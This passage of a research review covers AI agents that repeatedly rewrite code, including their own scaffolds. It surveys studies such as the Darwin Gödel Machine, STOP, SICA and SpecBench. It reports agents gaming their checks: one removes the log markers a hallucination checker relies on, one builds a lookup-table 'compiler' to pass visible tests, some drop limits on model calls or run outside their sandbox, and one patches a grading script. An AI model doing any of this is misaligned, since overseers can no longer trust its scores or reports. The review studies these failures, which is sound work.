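Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. On this measure, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These figures can't be compared directly with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, because that figure counted vulnerabilities of every severity. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain changed little (+0.13, −0.01 and −0.13 respectively). For Claude and DeepSeek, improvements in some chains offset the damage in others.

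However, scanners can miss the loss of a safeguard. In one chain, the model deleted a function that validated user input in response to a request to simplify the code. The database queries were still parameterised, so the scanners reported nothing new, even though the program had lost one of its two layers of protection.

Chen and colleagues looked for such losses by having Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after the ten rounds. With GPT-5-Nano and no safeguards, the reviewer found more hidden security problems after the rounds than before in 12.5% of chains. The figure was 20.8% when a scanner blocked every change that added a vulnerability it recognised. The paper suggests that passing the scan may lead the model to attempt larger rewrites. Its figures don't support this well, because the model changed about 72,000 lines in total without the scanner and about 71,000 with it.

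Some of that gap could be noise in the reviews. The same problem affects a more striking result: the reviewer found that reliability faults, such as unfinished methods, increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains across the three models. If a reviewer's counts vary from one reading to the next, even unchanged code will seem to get worse in a large share of cases. For GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, the average number of reliability faults fell slightly. Having the reviewer read some unchanged programs twice would show how much of the effect is real.

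### When there is something to fix

Repetition seems to work better when the starting code is flawed and each round targets the flaws. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), between a quarter and a third of the programs that five models first wrote contained vulnerabilities. The models then reviewed and revised their own code for three rounds. The share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, though the later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. This is consistent with the GPT-4o studies, because a security review can improve a program with an obvious vulnerability more than one that experts have already checked.

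Agyekum and Santos (2026) describe their study, *Does Fixing Break Security?*, as a conceptual replication of the experiment by Shukla and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as servers and storage. A checker reported security and syntax errors, and the models had up to five rounds to repair them. Both models were already available in December 2024, so the study doesn't test newer ones.

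The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% by the fourth round, then slipped to 82.6% in the fifth. Configurations that passed every check dropped out along the way, so the averages don't follow a fixed set. Of the 5,968 runs, 13.8% lost at least one check that had passed in the previous round. The figure falls to 3.3% if a check counts as lost only when it went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. This stricter count misses some real damage, such as a rewrite that removes encryption from one of two encrypted storage areas. The broader count includes cases where the overall state of a check is ambiguous.

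These results also allow a rough test of the assumed 1% rate. The losses average at least 0.2% per check per round on the strict count and about 2% on the broad one, across 30 checks and 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions. The true rates are higher because not every check applied to every configuration.

On the broad count, 36.6% of the lost checks passed again later, usually in the next round. The compounding formula assumes that a lost property never comes back, so it would overstate the damage for these checks. But the models had feedback from the checker on what had failed. If a later round of the village hall app removed the protection against double bookings, nothing would report the loss, and it would be repaired only by chance.

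Most losses came from restructuring, which would cause losses in other kinds of code too. In 79% of the rounds that lost a check, the model had added, removed or renamed whole blocks of the configuration, and Agyekum and Santos explain that security settings can disappear in the process. Rounds with a loss changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in the others. Larger changes were clearly associated with more damage here, unlike in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

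### Whether the changes settle down

Even when an instruction has no stopping point, a model might eventually stop changing the code if it made fewer changes each time. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested this in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, using GPT-5.1 and 230 short Java files that came from a public collection of algorithms and already followed good practice. Five times in a row, they gave the model the latest version of each file with the request "Refactor this code for improved readability."

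In the first round, 45% of the lines stayed the same. The share rose to 76% in the second round, then 86%, 89% and finally 92%. The model did most of its restructuring early, but it was still changing some lines in the last round.

By the end, the average file had grown from 58 to 73 lines of code, and the number of methods had roughly doubled. Almost all the comments within the code were gone. Such comments are sometimes the only record of why a strange-looking piece of code is there, and without that record, the model has less reason to keep the code in a later round.

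Peitek and colleagues also started from versions with no comments and versions with meaningless names. These ended up with similar amounts of code and numbers of methods, which suggests that GPT-5.1 applies a fairly stable standard of readability. The convergence was only partial, since rewriting made the original files and the copies without comments less alike, lowering their similarity score from 0.98 to about 0.87.

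The code mostly kept working. For the 154 files with usable tests, the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The failures typically involved edge cases, such as empty input. The loss was small over five rounds, but it might not stay small over 200.

Settling down would also weaken the compounding effect. Suppose the risk to an unguarded property is 1% in the first round and afterwards varies with the share of lines the model changes. If that share stays at 8% from the fifth round on, the property has about a 74% chance of surviving 200 rounds, compared with 13% if the risk stays at 1%. Nobody has tested whether the risk varies with the share of changed lines, but the example shows how much the result depends on $p$ being constant.

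Changes did not settle in the same way when the prompt emphasised variable and method names. GPT-5.1 kept renaming things in around 20% of the lines of the original files, sometimes switching back to names it had used before. Many names are equally good, so the model could always find an alternative. A large codebase may present a similar problem, since an agent that finishes one file can always find another that needs a test. This could explain why Gricha's codebase grew so much while the short Java files settled, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

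Agents that add features to their own code don't settle down either. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, programming projects that developed over three to eight stages. Each stage brought new requirements, so growth was part of the task. The agents kept their code but not their earlier conversations. To see whether complexity was piling up in a few functions, the study measured

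$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} m(f)}{\sum_f m(f)}, \qquad m(f)=CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC(f)$ is the number of independent paths through a function and $SLOC(f)$ is its length in lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the projects, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The code of 473 human-written Python projects deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Prompts that asked for good-quality code reduced the initial redundancy by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as before.

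### Which of the four outcomes this is

The clearest result is scope expansion. GPT-4o added caching and transactions to a database function when the prompt asked only for better code. The thousands of new tests in Gricha's codebase are a less clear example, because a request for quality arguably includes tests, though perhaps not that many.

Specification gaming doesn't explain most of these results, since no score decided which versions to keep in the experiments by Shukla and colleagues or Peitek and colleagues. The chains with a scanner may be an exception. Gaming would produce clean scans with more hidden problems, but the difference is too uncertain to establish that gaming occurred, and ordinary rewriting could produce the same pattern.

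There is no good evidence of goal drift. Chen and colleagues use the term "specification drift" for code moving away from its security requirements, which can happen without the model adopting a new goal. Peitek and colleagues' design nearly rules out goal drift, because each round used a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction and no memory of earlier rounds.

The security losses are real damage, but they aren't safety erosion, because only the edited program got worse, not the agent. The same is true of the deleted test in the village hall app. The losses would be safety erosion if the program were the agent's own scaffold.

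## What agents change when the code is their own

Suppose the volunteer types "improve this" in the wrong folder, and the agent starts on its own scaffold instead of the booking app. It would probably look for the same things as before, such as slow functions and untidy code, but the program it edits would also make the next edit.

The agent can repair a broken app function in the next round, but it may be unable to repair anything if it breaks its own file-editing tool. It could also shorten the script that runs its tests, which would weaken the check on every later edit. If it deleted old copies of itself to save space, the volunteer would have no earlier version to restore.

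How much of this can happen depends on what the designers let the agent edit, which varies widely between research systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The program changes its own code and is then run on a coding benchmark to check whether the change helped.

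The run starts with one deliberately simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. The model inside it is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Woolf used, with its weights frozen. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The main loop chooses a parent from an archive of the agents built so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed.
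3. The same model proposes one general improvement to the parent's coding ability and writes it up as a feature request.
4. The parent carries out the request in its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
5. The main loop tests the child on ten benchmark tasks and, if the child can still edit code, on fifty more. On SWE-bench, the strongest children go on to a total of 200 tasks.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The loop discards all other children.

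The choice of parent is random, with probabilities in proportion to a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks (0.047). A mediocre version therefore keeps a real chance of becoming a parent, and the score influences which agents reproduce more than which agents survive.

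The agent could not edit the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. o1, working from a fixed prompt, chose what to improve, and the agent chose only how to do it. Unlike an open instruction, the prompt and the benchmark largely defined what counted as better.

It is less clear whether the agent could change its own tests. In the published algorithm, the main loop runs the benchmark from outside the agent, but the ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses".

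### What the main run produced

Eighty rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, and repeated both runs with parts of the system changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
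| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each round builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, so that the editor never improved, the best result on SWE-bench was still 39.0%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on the agent changing itself. The remaining eleven points are the best available estimate of what self-modification added, but that estimate is somewhat uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave results similar to one another (an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points), but there are no such repeat runs for the SWE-bench comparison.

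Removing the archive did the most damage, because a bad edit then became the starting point for every later round. With the archive, the loop could return to any earlier agent, and it could also keep a weak version that might later lead to a better one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The archive worked partly because the agents couldn't edit it.

Many edits disabled the agent. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 agents generated (51.3%) could still edit code. The figure was 26 of 80 (32.5%) both without the archive and when the starting agent made every edit. Agents in this kind of loop routinely damage their own ability to work, even with a capable model and a narrow request.

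Some of the measured improvement was luck, so the full Polyglot benchmark gives a better estimate of it than the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% for the starting agent to 30.7% for the best agent. The starting agent did equally well on both sets of tasks, but the best agent scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark.

The edits were sensible. The agent learned to view part of a file and replace a passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use another model call to choose the best solution. Some of these changes were useful well beyond the original setting. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the redesigned scaffold solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold. The scaffold from the Polyglot run transferred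 less well, gaining little more than one point with either of two Claude models.

The request was to get better at coding, and the reported changes serve that purpose, so they don't look like goal drift or scope expansion.

### How far anyone looked for harm

Zhang and colleagues report finding "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and monitored scores and code changes. They also inspected logs and edits by hand for signs that an agent had memorised test answers, and found none. Memorisation was a real possibility because the prompt for o1 contained the benchmark's private tests.

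Reading the edits is a good way to find a backdoor or a hard-coded answer, but it doesn't reliably show whether the final agent would refuse harmful requests as often as the first one did, because a change can affect refusals without mentioning them. The paper's safety section describes no comparison of refusal rates, though it does describe a preliminary attempt to use the same loop to counter made-up model output. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

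The statement is therefore reasonable evidence that nothing conspicuous went wrong in 80 rounds. It says little about safety erosion.

### Who may edit what, and who judges the edit

An older system shows the same loop in a much simpler form. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to work on:

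$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $L$ is the language model and $\hat{u}$ is the average score an improver achieves on a set of algorithmic tasks. The improver $I_{t-1}$ appears twice, once as the program doing the editing and once as the code to edit.

Results on unseen problems improved over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes, such as replacing random strings in the code, that did little harm to the short solutions but ruined the longer improver. When most proposals were harmful, the loop could also select an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped.

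Zelikman and colleagues originally wrote limits on the number of model calls into the improver. Later versions often left the limits out, with "simplification" as the stated reason. While nothing else enforced the limits, versions that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those versions. In a small fraction of cases, the generated code also ran outside its sandbox. The models are now very old, so these rates don't tell us how often current models would do the same. The problem with the limits doesn't depend on the model, though, because an agent allowed to rewrite a program can delete any rule in it.

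*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that can edit its whole codebase, including the overseer it starts with. The overseer is a language model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. It can send the agent a message or stop it.

In each round, the best agent so far makes the next edit. "Best" means the highest value of

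$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

with a penalty for running out of time. Half of the value comes from being cheap and fast. Calls to an overseer cost money and may cost time, so an agent that removed its overseer and still solved as many tasks could come out ahead. That is a consequence of the formula, not an event that Robeyns and colleagues report.

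Two of SICA's four benchmarks are also defined inside the agent's codebase, so the agent could apparently change them. There is no sign of tampering in the scores. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on those two rose only from 82% to 91% and from 35% to 40%. The larger gain was on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where accuracy rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, with a drop to 27% in the round just before the peak. With only 50 tasks, chance alone could move accuracy several points in either direction.

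*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) revises the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent can edit the step that o1 had performed. A hyperagent contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that decides what to change, and it may rewrite either. It is told to modify any part of the codebase, which is close to an open instruction, although it can see its earlier scores. Because every edit to the codebase is authorised, scope expansion is almost impossible to establish.

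The agents used this freedom to give themselves a persistent memory and a record of how past versions had performed. Nobody had specified either addition, and both plausibly help with the task. The hyperagents improved about as much as the original system on coding. They did much better outside coding, where the fixed request for coding improvements had been of little use. Their accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0% to a median of 71%, partly because they learned to answer in the required format, which the starting agent never managed.

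A version of the older system that the researchers had adapted by hand to each subject scored 59% on the same task, and the difference was not statistically significant. So an editable improvement procedure may have saved human work without producing better results. There is better evidence that the procedure itself improved. Hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs were substantially better than the starting agent at producing agents for a new subject, grading mathematical proofs, even when the researchers stopped them from changing their improvement procedure further.

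In the main experiments, the choice of parents and the evaluation stayed fixed. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) gave the model control over part of the selection too. A single frozen model plays text-based games, rewrites the scaffold it plays with, and rewrites its strategy for rewriting that scaffold. It also chooses which versions to keep, and may keep a weak one that looks promising. It cannot change the outermost code, the game rewards, or the split between training and test tasks. Performance rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult games, but rewriting the scaffold did not help on a game that was too hard for the model.

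| System | What the agent may edit | What judges the edit |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that asks a model for improvements | Average score on algorithmic tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and workflow, on request | Benchmark score, through a fixed rule for choosing parents |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including the overseer | A formula combining score, cost and time |
| Hyperagents | Its task-solving code and its improvement procedure | Fixed tests and a fixed rule for choosing parents |
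| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Its scaffold and its rewriting strategy | The model itself, using rewards it can't change |

A numerical score guides the process in all five systems, so none of them shows what an agent does to its own code when the only criterion for keeping an edit is the instruction "make this better." The values experiment by Liang and colleagues came closer in one respect, since its agents could rewrite their own stated aims, but a scorer defined progress there too.

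### Measuring safety before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage that a coding benchmark would miss. It tested the safety of agents improved by existing methods, each of which changes one part of the agent: the model's weights, the memory, the tools or the workflow. None of these methods lets an agent freely rewrite its whole program, but memory, tools and workflow are the parts that such an agent would rewrite.

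To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model alternate between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model responded safely to harmful requests less often after this training than before it. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, the decline was gradual. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would not have prevented the decline.

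A separate agent, trained to operate a computer, lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. These results matter for anyone who retrains an agent on its own output, but they don't apply to systems with frozen weights.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies that seemed useful. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The weights were the same, and the notes came from ordinary bug fixing.

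It is unclear why advice about fixing bugs would have this effect. The notes may lead the agent to treat every request as a technical problem, or any long text placed before the request might weaken the refusal. A placebo text like the one Liang and colleagues used would help distinguish these explanations.

Another test examined what agents learn from past successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of invented experiences from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. Given these memories, several leading models followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, at the expense of the customer or the business. None followed it without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the experiences, the test shows that agents are susceptible to such a history, but not that they would usually acquire one. An agent did acquire one,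 though, in a simulation of 100 customer conversations. After it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it gave refunds much more readily. This is closer to specification gaming than to a new goal, since the rating was a proxy for good service.

In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the tool it had written. It then received a similar task in which a carelessly written tool would be dangerous. Across eight models, agents did the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 76%. Sometimes the saved tool was vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

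Agents were also bad at noticing malicious code hidden in public projects. The best of six models rejected such projects only 7.3% of the time instead of turning them into tools. Both results are worrying, but neither is a before-and-after comparison. An agent that writes insecure tools may have written insecure code all along, so these figures don't show that safety eroded.

### How a harmless-looking workflow weakens refusals

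For the workflow test, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a method that searches automatically for a better sequence of model calls. The search started with a single call that produced an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation for short programming problems, the winning workflow made three separate attempts and had the model combine them into a final answer. The workflow contained nothing about safety, but the share of harmful requests the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

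The fall needs no change in the model's willingness to refuse. If each attempt refuses with a probability of 36.3%, independently of the others, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation is rough because three attempts at the same request are not really independent, and a request that the model treats as clearly harmful should produce three refusals. When Shao and colleagues examined the answers, they also found that the last step tended to favour the more detailed attempt, which in a harmful task can be the more harmful one.

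The Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar change to its own workflow when it began making several attempts and using a model to choose between them. The change improved its coding, and a person reading the edit would have had no reason to object. It is unknown whether the change also weakened refusals, but the AFlow result shows why inspecting the code isn't enough to rule that out.

Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, added an instruction to the combining step to pay attention to safety, and gave the self-trained model more safety training.

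| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (bug-fixing strategies) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (bug-fixing strategies) | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory (invented experiences) | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
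| Workflow (three attempts combined) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (three attempts combined) | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Every remedy helped, but none fully restored the original behaviour. For the bug-fixing memory and the workflow, the added instruction recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the loss. A warning worked better against malicious public code, raising one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%, though the model still let through almost a third of the projects.

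The memory and workflow results are the clearest examples of safety erosion in a scaffold because they compare two versions of an agent with the same weights on the same requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more reliably after such changes. But the methods that caused the erosion were optimising for something harmless, and they are still ordinary ways to improve an agent.

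### A company's version of the loop

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar loop at the company Weco AI. An AI research agent ran for eight days without human intervention and proposed 99 rewrites of the code of another, pared-down agent. A rewrite was accepted only if it raised the pared-down agent's average grade on a set of research tasks, measured on data hidden from that agent. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a production agent that the company's staff had developed over two years. Repeat runs produced two shorter lists of improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites.

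Despite the title, the company's own production agent made all the edits in this run, working on a separate agent while staying the same itself. This resembles the comparison in which the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent made every edit. Srikanth and colleagues tested the closed loop separately by putting an improved agent in charge of further rewriting. After 50 rounds, it had reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the production agent. They call the result inconclusive, with three runs on each side, so it does not yet show that an agent that is better at research is also better at improving research agents.

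One accepted change affected the evaluation itself. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the rewritten agent included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and the description supports that. But the script graded hidden data, and the agent was supposed to influence the grade only by finding better solutions. Because the patch could also raise the grade without a better solution, it may account for some of the measured gain, though not for the improvements on four outside benchmarks that played no part in the selection.

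People still chose the tasks, wrote the selection rule and decided what to do with the result. That last decision is not straightforward. Srikanth and colleagues describe the improved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and don't know which components produce the gains and which are left over from earlier rounds.

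## How a score that selects changes gets gamed

Suppose the volunteer's agent now writes several new versions of the booking app every night, and the loop is supposed to keep the best one with nobody awake to choose it. The instruction "Improve this app" was enough to set the agent to work, but a program can't use it to compare two versions. The loop needs a score it can compute, such as the share of tests passed or the time a page takes to load, and it then keeps or discards edits based on that score.

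The loop could use a different judge. The volunteer could choose between versions herself, but she couldn't do that two hundred times. Another language model could read the versions and pick one, but its verdict would also be a stand-in for what she wants, and it might pick code that only looks careful. The five self-modifying systems described above all relied on numerical scores.

Developers who train models face the same problem. They build proxies from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. A loop that keeps the highest scorer also depends only on the ranking, so a score can exaggerate every improvement tenfold without doing harm, as long as the better version still scores higher.

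According to the survey, high proxy scores correlate with real quality early in training. If improvement loops behave the same way, real gains at the start are weak evidence that the score will remain a good measure of quality.

### How much of a gain is luck

Even an honest test makes mistakes. In the simplest model, a version's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. Both are measured relative to the starting version, are independent of each other, and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected true value of a version that scores $s$ is then

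$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

A version can score well because it is good or because it was lucky. On average, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between versions. If true values and errors vary equally, that share is half, so a version that seems ten points better is probably about five points better. The share is much smaller when the versions hardly differ and the test is noisy, as when a loop compares minor edits on a few dozen tasks.

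The formula also applies to the highest-scoring of many candidates. With equal variances, the best of 10 has an expected true value of 1.09 standard deviations of $V$, and the best of 200 has an expected true value of 1.94. In both cases, the expected score is twice the expected true value. Selection therefore exaggerates progress in this model, but searching more candidates still increases the expected true value of the winner.

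On Polyglot, roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent held up on the full benchmark. Luck could explain the shortfall without any gaming, though one agent's result isn't enough to estimate the variances.

The effect of luck is also simple to reduce. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the share of the measured gain that is real from a half to four-fifths.

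### Why a loophole is worse than luck

This model's assumptions fail when the agent can exploit a test. If the agent deletes the failing test for double bookings, the share of tests passed goes up. Rerunning the remaining tests and averaging the results can't remove the resulting error, because it is the same every time. The next round also starts from the version without the test, so the false gain carries over. And the error is no longer independent of the true value, because the edit that raises the score may also harm the app.

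To see how this affects a search, suppose that one candidate in a hundred contains an exploit that earns a perfect score but has a true value of zero. The others still follow the normal model with equal variances, and the loop keeps the highest scorer.

| Candidates compared | Chance that at least one contains the exploit | Expected true value if no exploit exists | Expected true value with the exploit |
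|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.94 | 0.26 |

More searching helps up to about 25 candidates. Beyond that, the growing chance of picking the exploit outweighs the benefit of having more versions without it to choose from. The winning score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watches only the score will think the search keeps improving. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and an exploit that damaged the program would make the last column worse.

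The calculation applies whether or not the agent wants to cheat, because an accidental edit with the same effect on the score would be selected just as often.

### A perfect score from a missing marker

The clearest example in a self-modifying agent comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault instead of raising a coding score. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its prompt became very long, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

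Zhang and colleagues ran each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without such inventions. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to Claude. Its score was the average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers turned up in the model's plain text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and told it not to change the markers.

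The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 without gaming the score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to detect invented tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting a claimed call from the text when no tool had run. The other agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool calls. It had stopped writing the markers that the checker looked for, so the checker could not detect them.

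A reviewer who didn't know that the checker relied on the text markers might well approve the edit. It replaces three log entries with one record that holds the tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Programmers often make changes like this for good reasons.

This leaves the agent's intent open. It may have worked out what the markers were for and removed them to pass the check, or it may equally have overlooked the instruction to leave them alone while tidying the log. A deliberate trick is somewhat less likely because the checker was hidden, so the agent couldn't read what it looked for. But the instruction was itself a hint that the markers mattered.

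Zhang and colleagues also found that gaming was more frequent when they didn't hide the checker's code from the agents. This suggests that some agents used what they had read, but the paper gives no rates, and an agent that can see the code may also change it just to tidy it.

A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The agent's code could write two kinds of marker, both protected by the same instruction, but only one kind would lower the score. If agents removed both kinds equally often, tidying would be enough to explain the removals. If they mostly removed the kind that lowered the score, the case for deliberate gaming would be much stronger.

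The answer makes no difference to the loop. With its perfect score, this agent was more likely to become a parent than the one that had partly solved the problem, and it would have passed the broken log on to its descendants. Protecting the checker was not enough, because its evidence still came from code that the agent could edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding gains are more convincing because they carried over to a different benchmark. Removing markers from a log should not produce that kind of gain. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, although the run had never used Polyglot for selection. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

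### Programs that pass the tests they can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a visible test score can overstate success on ordinary software. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and these check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

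$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer loop repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program, using one of three methods. "Linear" always continued from the latest version, "Autoresearch" also did this but kept track of the highest-scoring version, and "AIDE" branched from the most promising version.

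Nearly all the combinations came close to a perfect visible score, but the held-out scores were much lower and varied a lot. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points with all three methods. For Codex, the gap was largest with Autoresearch, as expected if keeping the top scorer favours versions that fit the visible tests. But for OpenCode, Autoresearch did better than AIDE, so the choice of method has no simple effect. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap.

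The gap also grew with task length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only loosely, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, and some short tasks had features that were hard to combine.

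Much of this gap isn't gaming in the usual sense. The following programs show how different the causes can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler by Codex, using a lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

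The lookup table is plainly an exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that recognised each test program and returned the stored answer. The same search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed about half the visible tests. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher, although the real compiler was much more useful. The table is an example of the one-in-a-hundred candidate in the model above.

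The database's handlers, by contrast, work separately but don't share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found that such isolated features and missed edge cases were far more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. An agent that built each feature in good faith but couldn't fit them together would produce the same numbers.

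Claude's compiler was developed against a test suite other than SpecBench. That suite checks that valid programs run correctly, but most of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs. So a program can show a 14.5-point gap without anyone having selected it for its visible SpecBench score. The same explanation still applies in a milder form, since the compiler mostly failed at something its developers' suite didn't check.

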